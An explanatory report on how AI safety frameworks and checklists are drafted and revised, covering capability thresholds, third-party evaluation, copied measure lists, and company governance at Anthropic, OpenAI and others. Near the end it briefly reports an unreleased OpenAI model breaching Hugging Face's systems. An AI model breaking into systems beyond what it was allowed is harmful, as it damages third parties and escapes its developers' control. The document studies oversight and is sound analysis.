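# How AI safety frameworks and checklists are drafted, and which measures they include

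## What AI safety frameworks, codes and checklists are

An AI safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will assess and reduce severe risks from its most capable AI models. Governments, standards bodies and campaign groups write related documents, such as guidance, codes of practice and scorecards. All these documents list things that a developer, the company that trains a model, should do to keep its systems safe. Each item is a measure, an action meant to make a harm from AI less likely or less severe. Many authors call it a "mitigation". A measure can be a piece of software, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with a nerve agent, or an organisational practice, such as letting outsiders test a model before its release.

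### The kinds of document

Companies write their own safety frameworks. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Nvidia. Most frameworks focus on a few extreme dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act on their own. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), only a minority cover other risks, such as large-scale discrimination.

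Many of the measures in these frameworks are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own framework. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, is the ninth version since September 2023. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises that other people had relied on, though he thanked the company for announcing the change in advance.

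Guidance comes from a government or a public institute, and companies may choose whether to follow it. A code of practice is also voluntary, but it is tied to a law. A company that signs the code and follows it can use it to show that it meets a legal duty, while a company that does not sign still has that duty. The main example is the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice.

A standard is a specification agreed by a recognised standards body, with enough detail for an auditor to check whether a company conforms. Companies do not have to follow a standard unless a law or contract requires it. AI companies already use ISO 27001, a standard for information security. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic planned to align its security programme with it.

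A checklist divides the work into items that someone confirms one by one. Staff can go through one before a release, or an outside group can use one to grade companies and publish the results as a scorecard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) cites three such efforts: the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings, and AI Lab Watch. The companies being graded need not have agreed to the items, so a bad grade has little effect on them beyond harming their reputation.

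A document's name doesn't reliably show what kind of document it is. OpenAI's "Preparedness Framework", Google DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" and Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy" are all safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) summarises a comparison by the Oxford AI Governance Institute that found the published frameworks increasingly share a structure but differ in terminology and specificity. The frameworks also generally don't draw on the wider literature on risk management.

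### Where they came from

In the late 2010s, AI safety documents were usually lists of ethics principles. The Asilomar principles (2017) and the OECD's AI principles (2019) named values such as transparency but did not specify what a developer should do about a particular model.

Anthropic's framework, the first from a company, took effect on 19 September 2023. Anthropic hoped that others would copy it and that such policies would become "voluntary industry standards" or influence laws, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*.

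The UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) just over five weeks later. It had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the AI Safety Summit it hosted on 1 and 2 November, and it wrote this document to help readers interpret and compare those policies. The document described nine processes, six of which many leading companies had already committed to in July 2023. The other three were monitoring of misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", an approach close to the one Anthropic had just published. The government called the nine processes a "potential menu" for a very small number of companies and said it was not mandating any combination of them.

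At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, many developers agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, explains that this committed each company to publishing its own framework. According to *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, the companies agreed to define the levels of risk they will not tolerate, with input from trusted outsiders that can include their home governments. They also agreed to keep checking whether their measures are adequate, and to take action such as restricting further development and release if a model passes a threshold for which they have no effective safeguards.

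Legislators then took up the idea. thezvi counts California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that codified it. Such laws require the largest developers to publish a framework, even if they never promised to.

### How a framework joins a danger to a safeguard

Drafters of a framework start from a threat model, a description of how an AI system could lead to a particular harm. They work out what the system would have to be able to do, then set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the framework requires stronger measures. The resulting rule is that if a model can do X, the company must have safeguard Y in place or hold the model back.

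In the first row of the table in Anthropic's policy, the threat model is an individual or group with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, who makes and uses a chemical or biological weapon with an AI system's help. A model crosses the threshold when it can help such people "significantly". The measures include classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers), access controls for trusted users whom Anthropic exempts from that screening, rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards, and security controls. In the next row, the threat is a well-funded team attempting a novel weapon. The recommended measures are similar but have to withstand a much stronger attacker.

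The UK government advised developers to tie each threshold to observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had reached it. It suggested adding lower "buffer" thresholds, so that a model that improves between two tests does not exceed the main threshold. It also advised developers to reassess the remaining risk after the safeguards are in place, because the measures agreed in advance may turn out to be too weak.

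Drafters mostly use capability as a stand-in for risk, though the two are only loosely linked. Bengio and colleagues found that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a capability to its possible real-world effects, and that the field lacks clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable.

It can be hard to tell even whether the "if" condition has been met. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for the rate of progress to double, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In the policy's example, more computing power and better algorithms each bring a threefold gain in a normal year, so the effective scale of training grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, one year brings two years' growth, or 9 × 9 = 81 times. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes how this threshold was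 applied. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calculated from the unredacted version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The system card (the safety document issued with a model) for its newest release, dated one day earlier, included the judgement that this model had not met it.

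The "then" part of these if-then commitments has also loosened. Since February 2026, Anthropic has kept two lists for each threshold, one of what it plans to do itself and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Under the second list, developers should provide a "strong argument" that the danger is under control, but Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following that list if other developers do not. It does promise to delay development where necessary if it has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up.

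### One measure, several wordings

These documents differ in how binding they are, most visibly on third-party evaluation, which is testing or review of a model or a company by people outside the company. Nearly everyone who writes about frameworks supports some version of it before release.

The UK government's guidance recommends that developers allow "independent, external evaluators to conduct model evaluations, especially pre-deployment". It says evaluators need enough time, a version of the model without its safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and freedom to discuss what they find, apart from sensitive details. The guidance is voluntary, so developers can refuse evaluators access without breaking any rule.

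Under the Seoul commitments, a company's framework must explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing its models' risks. A company that involves no outsiders could meet this commitment by saying so.

Anthropic's policy sets deadlines and names officers, but it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances. The company must obtain a review if a risk report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the AI-research threshold, and the public version omits so much that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the first condition a very high bar. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body within Anthropic's governance, can also request a review. It approves the reviewer, who may have no financial interest in the company. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board receiving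 it and have 30 days to comment.

Anthropic's external reviews do not have to happen before a model is released. The reviewers examine a report that is published every three to six months and covers models already in use. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions outsiders to check that it followed its own procedures. Employees can report breaches, and serious ones go to the board. The section on external review does not require the company to withhold a model if a review is late or damning.

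A company that signs the European code agrees to outside evaluation of a model before release, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code is backed by a legal duty that the European Commission can enforce.

METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is an example of current outside review. It went ahead although Anthropic had not yet designated any model as past the threshold. METR's staff had about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed employees, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR takes no payment for such work, though developers give it access to their models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was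 low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose any redactions and whether the missing material mattered to the findings. The review is a serious check and more candid than a company's own account, but it came out on 5 November, almost four months after the date it covers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks voluntary arrangements are not enough. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that he wants the law to require independent testing and to let regulators stop the training or release of a model that fails, a consequence that voluntary arrangements lack.

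### What every drafter has to decide

Whoever writes one of these documents has to decide what to consider, who chooses, what evidence suffices and what to leave out.

The candidate list is the set of measures that drafters start from, before they cut any. The UK government collected its candidates from companies, research institutes, academics and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum drew on the Seoul commitments, its members' existing frameworks and expert input. Both methods favour ideas that influential people or organisations have already written down.

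Sometimes very few people choose which measures to include. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The Forum's brief reflects a preliminary consensus among its member companies, which would themselves have to carry out the measures. The UK government chose the measures on its list and left each company to decide which ones applied to it.

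The UK government required little evidence for the practices it included. Academics and civil society were still only considering some of them, and the government warned that some might prove infeasible or undesirable. Anthropic's "strong argument" standard sounds stricter, but the company concedes that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Bengio and colleagues describe important gaps in the evidence on how well safeguards work in real use. They attribute these gaps partly to models changing too fast for researchers to test them under realistic conditions.

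An omitted measure is one that could plausibly reduce risk but that a document does not contain. Drafters sometimes give a reason for an omission. Anthropic limits its policy to the "most central measures" against catastrophic risks and deals with other obligations elsewhere, and the Forum did not add further categories of risk because its members had not broadly agreed on them. The UK government, by contrast, acknowledged that there were valuable measures nobody had yet considered. A reader who notices that a measure is missing cannot tell from the finished list alone whether the drafters considered and rejected it or never thought of it.

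## How the list of candidate measures is compiled

Drafters can find candidate measures in four main ways. They can read earlier lists, borrow from other industries, use a threat model to work out where a safeguard would help, or ask experts for ideas. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024) includes its list at three stages, so readers can see which measures were cut.

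### Reading earlier lists

Later authors have reused the list of 50 practices in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023). For that paper, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues asked experts whether companies that want to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks) should adopt each practice. They collected the practices from what AI companies already did or planned to do, proposals in the literature, and conversations with experts and colleagues. For example, tests for dangerous capabilities were already in use, while incident reporting came from the literature.

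Schuett and colleagues gave no rule for choosing among the candidates. They wrote that the list was "clearly not comprehensive" and was limited by the length of the survey. They deliberately kept the wording abstract and did not specify how or when a company should carry out each practice.

Their paper includes a simple model of how a practice becomes law. Companies experiment, best practices emerge, standards bodies draw on them, and legislators write the standards into law. A measure that no company has tried has no obvious way into that process, although the survey included some proposals from the literature.

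In *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025), Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues compiled a list of 831 measures from 13 documents. They began with an initial set of documents, searched its references for more, and looked for works by high-profile authors and organisations. Following references tends to lead to documents that already cite one another.

### Borrowing from other industries

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) borrows mainly from aviation and nuclear power, where engineers use a method called probabilistic risk assessment. They draw an event tree, which starts from an initial fault and branches forward through what could happen next, and a fault tree, which starts from a failure and works backward to its possible causes. They then estimate how likely and how severe each scenario is, and compare the result with a risk level that a regulator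 has set in advance.

The US Federal Aviation Administration allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Campos and colleagues suggest that AI developers also set a limit, such as a chance of no more than 10% per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They accept that full quantification is difficult for now, and would have experts estimate many of the probabilities. The method borrowed from aviation is sound, but these estimates are much less reliable than the figures aircraft engineers use.

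Drafters also borrow individual measures from other industries. The UK government compares its process for reporting AI vulnerabilities to the "bug bounty" programmes that reward outsiders for finding flaws in software. Know-your-customer checks, in which a company verifies who its users are, come from finance. Some experts surveyed by Uuk and colleagues cited finance as a good precedent for these checks, but others pointed out that the checks have limits even in finance. One expert was sceptical of risk committees and similar structures after seeing financial firms game them. A measure's record in another industry is a good reason to consider it, but drafters still need evidence that it works for AI.

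Terms borrowed from other fields can also confuse respondents. When Schuett and colleagues asked about "enterprise risk management", a quarter of the respondents answered "I don't know", and the researchers conceded that they should have explained it better. Definitions can also narrow the list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses "risk mitigation" only for measures that reduce harm. This excludes transferring a risk to someone else, as insurance does, although the international risk-management standard ISO 31000 counts that as a way to treat a risk.

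### Working from a threat model

Campos and colleagues recommend that developers break each threat model into steps. One step might be a criminal group using a model to find flaws in software. Drafters can then look for measures that would block that step, such as a filter on certain requests or early access to the model for the people who maintain the software. This method starts from the harm, so it can produce a measure that nobody has listed before.

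Compiling measures from risk scenarios only covers the scenarios that someone has thought of. To find the missing ones, Campos and colleagues recommend open-ended red teaming, in which testers look for dangers without a fixed set of categories. They give the example of models that can read very long texts. Developers had worried about models learning dangerous biology in training, but these models can also learn it from documents that a user supplies. A developer that relied on removing such documents from the training data would need another safeguard.

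This method often produces familiar measures. Campos and colleagues note that few measures exist against the most serious AI risks, so developers tend to treat their safeguards as fixed and vary how capable their models are. Saeri and colleagues found explicit links between measures and risks in seven of their 13 documents, implicit links in two, and none in four.

### Asking experts for proposals

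Schuett and colleagues asked respondents which practices were missing from the survey, and they suggested 50 more. With a couple of exceptions, only one person suggested each practice. The suggestions included capping model size, saving logs of interactions with AI systems, and protecting whistleblowers. Uuk and colleagues also asked for additions and received dozens, including on-site inspections, criminal liability for some harms, and a compulsory delay between training a model and releasing it.

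In both surveys, respondents proposed additional measures too late for the others to rate them. When Uuk and colleagues compiled their starting list, they copied the 50 practices the earlier survey had asked about but left out the 50 its respondents had suggested.

Asking experts can improve a list of measures if later drafters read their suggestions. The 2023 survey's 50 statements did not include whistleblower protection, and just one anonymous respondent suggested it. It later became one of Uuk and colleagues' eight priority measures. They cite the appendix page with that suggestion, along with risk-management guidance by Anthony Barrett and colleagues.

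### How 110 measures became 27

Uuk and colleagues wanted to know which measures experts considered effective against the large-scale risks named in the EU's AI Act. They started with a narrative literature review, choosing what to read using their own expertise and judgement rather than the repeatable search procedure of a systematic review.

The initial list has 110 items. The first 50 are the statements from the 2023 survey, almost word for word. Another nine are the processes in the UK government's guidance, copied so directly that one item ends with the government's introduction to the next two. These two documents supplied 59 of the 110 items. Several of the rest describe what OpenAI and Google already did with their own models.

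Uuk and colleagues cut this list of 110 items to 37 measures. Many items overlapped, which explains part of the reduction, but they also dropped some distinct ideas, including isolating dangerous models from networks, tracking every copy of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), treating a company's internal use of a model like a public release, and setting rules for retiring models. The paper does not explain these cuts individually.

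In June 2024, 15 people attending a workshop at a conference of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in California, rated the 37 measures on how well each would reduce risk over the next five years if companies carried it out properly. The main survey then used a list of 27 measures.

| Change | Measures |
|---|---|
| Dropped | Preventing capability jumps; publishing risk assessments; input data audits; user access restrictions; deepfake restrictions; identifiers of AI-generated content |
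| Merged into "risk-focused governance structures" | Internal audits; chief risk officers; board risk committees; ethics reviews; dual control (two people approve critical decisions) |
| Merged into one measure on reporting | Safety incident reports; security information sharing |
| Merged into "deploying powerful models in stages" | Staged deployment; staged release before open-sourcing |
| Added | External assessment of testing procedure; sharing safety cases |

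Six measures disappeared, nine became three, and two were new, so 37 − 6 − 6 + 2 = 27.

Uuk and colleagues say they used insights from the workshop to refine the list, but don't give a reason for each change. Low ratings explain some of the changes. The five lowest-rated measures were identifiers of AI-generated content, deepfake restrictions, dual control, user access restrictions and ethics reviews. Uuk and colleagues dropped three of these and merged the other two into the measure on governance. One participant objected that bad actors could avoid identifiers by using open-source models, and another that a banned user could easily open a new account.

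The other three dropped measures were not among the lowest five. One of them, publishing risk assessments, had five sources, more than most of the measures that were kept. External assessment of testing procedure (having outsiders check how a company tests for dangerous capabilities) was added with a single source and no workshop rating, and it became one of the eight priority measures.

The wording of some measures also changed. A workshop participant commented that risk thresholds would be effective if legitimate third parties identified them, and the final version specifies thresholds set by a third party. "Transparent governance structures" originally meant telling the public how a company makes its most important decisions, but in the final list it meant telling a regulator. "Sharing safety cases" has the same description, which looks like a mistake, since a safety case is a structured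 argument that a system is safe enough to use.

Survey respondents then suggested some of the missing measures themselves. They proposed watermarks for AI-generated content and a public repository of impact assessments, both similar to measures that the authors had dropped after the workshop. They also proposed monitoring models after release, which had appeared several times among the original 110 items but never became a separate measure in the survey.

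### What the selection criteria favour

Uuk and colleagues list eight criteria for including a measure. They asked whether it addressed a main driver of systemic risk, could plausibly reduce that risk, targeted a weak point in risk management, and was neither too general nor too specific. They also asked whether experts had recommended it for similar risks, whether it fit standard risk-management practice, whether it had worked in related contexts, and whether some companies, but not all, already used it.

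A newly invented measure fails at least three of the eight criteria, because nobody has recommended, tested or adopted it. Only one criterion requires evidence that a measure has worked. The authors don't state how many criteria a measure had to meet, and they published no scores, so another team could not repeat the selection.

The criteria let in some new ideas. Unlearning, a set of techniques for removing a specific harmful ability from a trained model, made the list based on two papers from 2024. It also made practical sense to prefer familiar measures, because the authors wanted to inform the European code of practice, which was due by May 2025, and its drafters needed measures that companies could carry out soon. Still, respondents had to choose their ten preferred measures from these 27, so any bias in the selection carried over into the results.

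### Tracing third-party audits to their sources

Uuk and colleagues cite sources for each of the 27 measures. For third-party audits before a model's release, they cite the commitments that companies made to the White House in July 2023, guidance from the Partnership on AI (a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society), the survey by Schuett and colleagues, and the UK government's guidance. These four sources are not independent of one another, so they are weaker evidence of broad support than four independent sources would be.

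The UK government includes outside evaluation under model evaluations and red teaming, one of the six processes it took from the companies' July 2023 commitments, so its guidance and the White House document share an origin. Schuett and colleagues give third-party audits as an example of a practice companies were planning, citing a 2023 post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They also mention an extensive academic literature on audits. They hoped their findings would inform work at the Partnership on AI, which was then developing shared protocols for large models.

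At least three of the four sources rest partly on companies' stated intentions. Of the four, one is a set of promises, two are guidance and one is an opinion survey, so none measured whether audits had prevented harm.

Later collections then included the same measure. Saeri and colleagues include the 2023 survey, the UK guidance and the paper by Uuk and colleagues among their 13 documents. A count of the documents that recommend outside audits would include all three separately, even though Uuk and colleagues took the measure partly from the other two.

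Third-party audits are a fairly typical case. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey, the UK guidance or both for 21 of their 27 measures, and for three of those they cite only the survey. The same people also appear repeatedly. Noemi Dreksler co-wrote both surveys. Anthony Barrett answered both, and Uuk and colleagues cite his guidance for ten of the measures.

Schuett and colleagues asked only whether companies should commission audits before deploying powerful models. Uuk and colleagues added that the auditors, who could be governments or independent third parties, should be able to train the model further or have other suitable technical access. These details made the proposal more specific but added no evidence that audits work.

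### What copying does well and badly

Copying has advantages. When drafters use terms in the same way, readers can compare what different companies promise. Saeri and colleagues found that authors use "red teaming" for different activities, carried out by different people, so a company can claim to do it without readers knowing what it did. Copying also favours measures known to be workable. If one developer already tests its models for dangerous capabilities before release, others will find it hard to argue that such tests are impossible.

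The main disadvantage is that repetition looks like confirmation. If one group proposes a measure and nine others copy it into their own lists, a reader sees ten recommendations. The nine decisions to keep the measure are some evidence for it, since each group could have rejected it, but they are much weaker evidence than ten separate findings. Copying also spreads omissions. Anyone who starts from the 27 measures will not see that isolating dangerous models was once on the list.

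Drafters could reduce both problems by recording where each measure first appeared and whether anyone there had tested it. Uuk and colleagues partly did this by publishing their sources and earlier lists, which is more than many drafters do.

### Fictitious references in South Africa's draft policy

A measure can be traced to its source only if that source exists. South Africa's communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the country's draft national AI policy in April 2026 after it emerged that at least six of the 67 works in its reference list were fictitious. According to the news site TechCentral, the most plausible explanation is that an AI tool generated the fictitious references and the drafters included them without checking.

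Saeri and colleagues tried using language models to extract measures from documents and compared the results with their own reading. The models sometimes added measures that weren't in the documents, combined separate ones or left some out, so the researchers extracted the measures themselves.

A drafter can catch a fictitious reference by looking it up. Circular citation is harder to catch, because every document exists and contains roughly what the drafter claims. To detect it, someone has to read each source and find out what it was based on.

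After the withdrawal, Malatsi appointed an independent panel, chaired by the AI researcher Benjamin Rosman, to rebuild the policy. Officials planned to take the new draft to cabinet in November 2026, or in January 2027 at the latest. Jeanette Morwane, a senior official in the department, told TechCentral that the department was reconsidering the seven new institutions in the original, which included an AI safety institute and an insurance fund. The chair of the parliamentary committee wanted to strengthen existing regulators instead, an objection unrelated to the references. Morwane also said the policy's principles and vision remained intact. Most of the 67 references may well have been genuine, but the drafters' main ideas probably never depended much on them.

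## How AI companies decide what goes into their own frameworks

Senior executives usually make the final decision on what a company's safety framework requires and whether a particular model meets those requirements. Safety staff advise the executives, and a board can overrule the executives. Regulators and outside experts can comment on a framework but don't vote on it.

### Who decides at OpenAI

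Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of the company's own safety leaders, reviews the evidence on each model and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. A committee of the board can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision or order a different one. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

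OpenAI's advisory group has little independence from the leadership it advises. Leadership appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and can make decisions without consulting the group. OpenAI notes that the group cannot "filibuster". The framework has no separate procedure for exceptions and has little need for one, because leadership can accept whatever risk remains after the safeguards are in place.

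OpenAI also keeps a lot of freedom over individual measures. For each release, staff work out how severe harm could come about, choose safeguards against each possibility, and decide how to test each safeguard and what counts as a pass. An appendix gives examples, such as identity checks on users and a second AI model that monitors the first, but OpenAI warns that these are not a "definitive checklist". The security rules are stricter, and require any model that reaches the "High" capability threshold, meaning that it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, to have a set of security practices that includes regular outside audits.

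In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI gave the technical work to a Preparedness team, which would run evaluations and write reports. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, thezvi liked that version's separate thresholds for releasing a model and for training it further. In the 2025 version, an advisory group and the head of the safety organisation oversee the framework's design, but OpenAI doesn't say who writes the text.

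In May 2026 OpenAI added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under Californian law and the European code of practice. Lawyers have more control over this one. The legal department runs the process for changing it and decides which changes are necessary, though safety leaders, executives and the heads of security, compliance and legal affairs can all propose them. Important changes go to the board's safety committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, and OpenAI promises to publish them with its reasons within 30 days. OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

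### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's board makes the final decision on changes to the company's safety framework. It must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust first but doesn't need the Trust's agreement.

The trust has had powers over outside reviews only since April 2026, when Anthropic also promised it regular briefings. Neither change lets the trust stop a release or restore a measure that the board has cut.

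Anthropic needs exceptions less than it used to, because much of its current policy consists of plans and recommendations. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised that if a model required safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels", a phrase that left it plenty of room for judgement.

Employees provide a further check at both companies. OpenAI's staff can ask for a summary of a model's test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Since early 2026, Anthropic's staff have been able to ask informally whether something might breach the policy, as well as report breaches.

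### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind named three councils as examples of bodies that might approve the response when a model approaches a threshold: its own AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. Google could therefore use a different body.

Under Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, staff assess a model's remaining risk, and a "leadership team" can then approve the model, ask for more testing or require more safeguards. The framework does not identify who is on the team, whereas OpenAI's at least makes the chief executive answerable for the decision.

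### How outside templates shape the frameworks

Companies draw on earlier work when they write their frameworks. METR first proposed responsible scaling policies, and OpenAI acknowledges that proposal as a source for its governance framework. METR's later *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what the published frameworks share, including conditions for halting development, a schedule for evaluations, oversight arrangements and a process for updating the policy.

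METR also offers a fill-in draft, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable. It begins with preliminary tests that take few resources and has headings for thresholds, measures and updates. The structure is sensible, but many of the details are placeholders, so a company that uses it still has to decide how strict to be.

The Frontier Model Forum's brief on the components of a framework has a similar effect, but it draws partly on what the Forum's member companies had already written. OpenAI lists the Forum among the groups whose feedback it uses to assess risks. Companies also copy from one another directly. OpenAI credits Anthropic with the idea of separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, and says Meta informed its criteria for choosing which risks to track.

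These templates help explain why the frameworks look alike. They have much less influence over how demanding the frameworks are, and they can't make a company keep a measure. In August 2025, METR listed conditions for halting development as a common element of the frameworks. Six months later, Anthropic made its commitment to halt development depend on what its competitors were doing.

### The main revisions

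| Date | Framework | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic, version 1.0 | First framework from a company |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, first version | Persuasion among the tracked risks |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, first version | First set of capability thresholds |
| October 2024 | Anthropic, version 2.0 | Six months between evaluations instead of three |
| February 2025 | Google DeepMind, second version | Recommended security levels for each threshold |
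| March 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; two AI-research thresholds instead of one |
| April 2025 | OpenAI, version 2 | No tracking of persuasion; AI self-improvement as a category of its own |
| May 2025 | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fewer kinds of insider that security must resist |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind, third version | New threshold for harmful manipulation |
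| February 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.0 | No unconditional pledge to pause; roadmaps and Risk Reports |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, versions 3.1 and 3.2 | Clearer AI-research threshold; new powers for the trust |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, version 3.3 | Revised threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

When OpenAI tracks a risk, it measures the relevant ability before each covered release and prepares safeguards in case a model crosses a threshold. Until April 2025 it tracked persuasion, the risk that people could use a model to manipulate others on a large scale.

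OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced five criteria for tracking a risk. The risk has to be plausible, measurable, severe and "net new", meaning that nobody could cause the same harm with the tools available in 2021. The harm must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet the criteria, but didn't specify which ones it failed. It pointed to its definition of severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A manipulated election could do great harm without fitting that definition.

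OpenAI also argued that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, such as technology that records where content came from. It said it would continue to ban the use of its products for political campaigning or lobbying and to investigate influence operations.

These reasons are fairly sensible, but OpenAI published the criteria in the same revision that removed persuasion, so outsiders had no chance to argue about them before OpenAI applied them. A risk can also come off the tracked list for reasons other than being small. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. Its analysis suggested that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, and it planned to prioritise research on them.

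OpenAI brought manipulation back 13 months later in its governance framework. That document covers influence operations and election interference, and its definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI most likely brought manipulation back for legal reasons, since it wrote the document to comply with legislation. The commitment is limited, though. OpenAI defines three levels of capability for cyberattacks but none for manipulation. It calls its approach "exploratory" and still thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

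Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion in September 2025, when it added a threshold for harmful manipulation. The two companies had access to much the same public research, so they probably disagreed less about the evidence than about which harms belong in a framework.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Under its original policy, Anthropic would have to pause training more powerful models if their abilities outgrew its safety measures. It committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic ended that unconditional commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the policy.

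Anthropic explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone get a worse result than they would by acting together. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

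Anthropic also argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has become dangerous, or which safeguards will be enough, and its own record supports this. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of evaluations three days late and had left some basic techniques out of other evaluations. The original policy also called for a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold scale-up of a model, but Anthropic found that it could not confidently predict with its methods whether its tests provided that margin. By February 2026, the company found it increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed its AI-research threshold, and the judgement had become more subjective than it wanted.

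Anthropic replaced the old commitments with a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap lists the company's goals for security, alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend), safeguards and public policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself against, not as "hard commitments". By April it had met two of them by starting a set of ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards. The Risk Reports explain what the models can do, how they could cause harm, what the safeguards achieve, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risk.

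GovAI welcomed both documents for making Anthropic more transparent, but noted that they still depend largely on the company's account of itself. It worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, it preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company would not keep.

Poor information is a good reason to rewrite thresholds and lists of safeguards, but a weak reason to drop the pledge to pause, because a company that doesn't know which safeguards will work can still promise to stop until it finds some. Anthropic's case for dropping the pledge therefore depends on competition. A lone pause could increase the total risk if less careful rivals were close behind, or reduce it if they were far behind or if the pause persuaded governments to act. Anthropic argues that a pause could increase the risk, but doesn't estimate how likely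 that is.

After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate, which any company can do without a framework.

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its framework ten months before Anthropic did. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

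### OpenAI rewrites its rules

OpenAI reserves its highest threshold, "Critical", for models that could create a completely new way of causing severe harm. In April 2025 it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It promised to "halt further development" of any model that reached this level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It then announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, the company explained that its models were approaching or crossing thresholds it had first drafted in 2023. It denied that the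 changes were solely a response to the breach.

As of December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new framework, but it has described many of the new rules in posts. These rules go well beyond the 2025 text.

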